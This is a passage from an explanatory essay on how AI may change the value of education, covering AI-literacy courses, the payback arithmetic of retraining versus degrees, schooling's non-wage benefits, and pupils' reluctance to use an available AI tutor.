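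Most pupils will use AI, so teaching them to use it is appealing. But a third of the change in job requirements that Deming and Noray found came from particular software packages, which suggests that a course built around one AI product would date quickly. The ability to tell when an answer is wrong should last longer, and pupils develop it largely by learning the subject. The Turkish pupils who copied a chatbot's wrong answers had not understood the textbook topic they were working on.

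Repeated study suits a labour market in which skills keep changing, and a short course is less risky than a long degree. If a year of training costs $40,000 in lost pay and raises earnings by $12,000 a year, the skill must hold its value for a little over three years to make up the loss. For a four-year course that costs $160,000 in lost pay and raises earnings by $20,000 a year, the skill must hold its value for eight years. Neither calculation includes fees. But in the European surveys, men with vocational schooling trained less, even though their skills seemed to become outdated sooner. Training accounts that people have to claim for themselves could therefore mostly help graduates.

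If demand for labour fell across the economy, none of this would keep wages up. A student who expected this might reasonably refuse to give up four years of pay for a degree. But a student who skipped the degree and was wrong would lose a good deal, because qualifications would probably still matter if demand held up.

### Education apart from earnings

People also go to school for reasons other than salary. In a 2011 review of the research, Oreopoulos and the economist Kjell Salvanes concluded that schooling leads people to make better decisions about health, marriage and parenting, and makes them more patient and trusting. Governments also pay for schools so that voters can follow an argument, which may matter more when AI can write a persuasive case for almost any position.

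If wages fell, these benefits would probably shrink too, though less than the pay premium. Educated people are healthier partly because they have better jobs and more money, and researchers have observed them only in economies where education raised pay. If AI made countries rich and work scarce, the value of schooling would depend on whether it helped people use their time better, and nobody has data on that.

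Pupils' lack of effort could be a problem before then. The tutor in Tennessee was free and one click away, but most pupils who got stuck did not ask it anything. Many teenagers work at school partly because they expect it to lead to a job. If they stopped believing that, schools would need another way to persuade them to do difficult work themselves.
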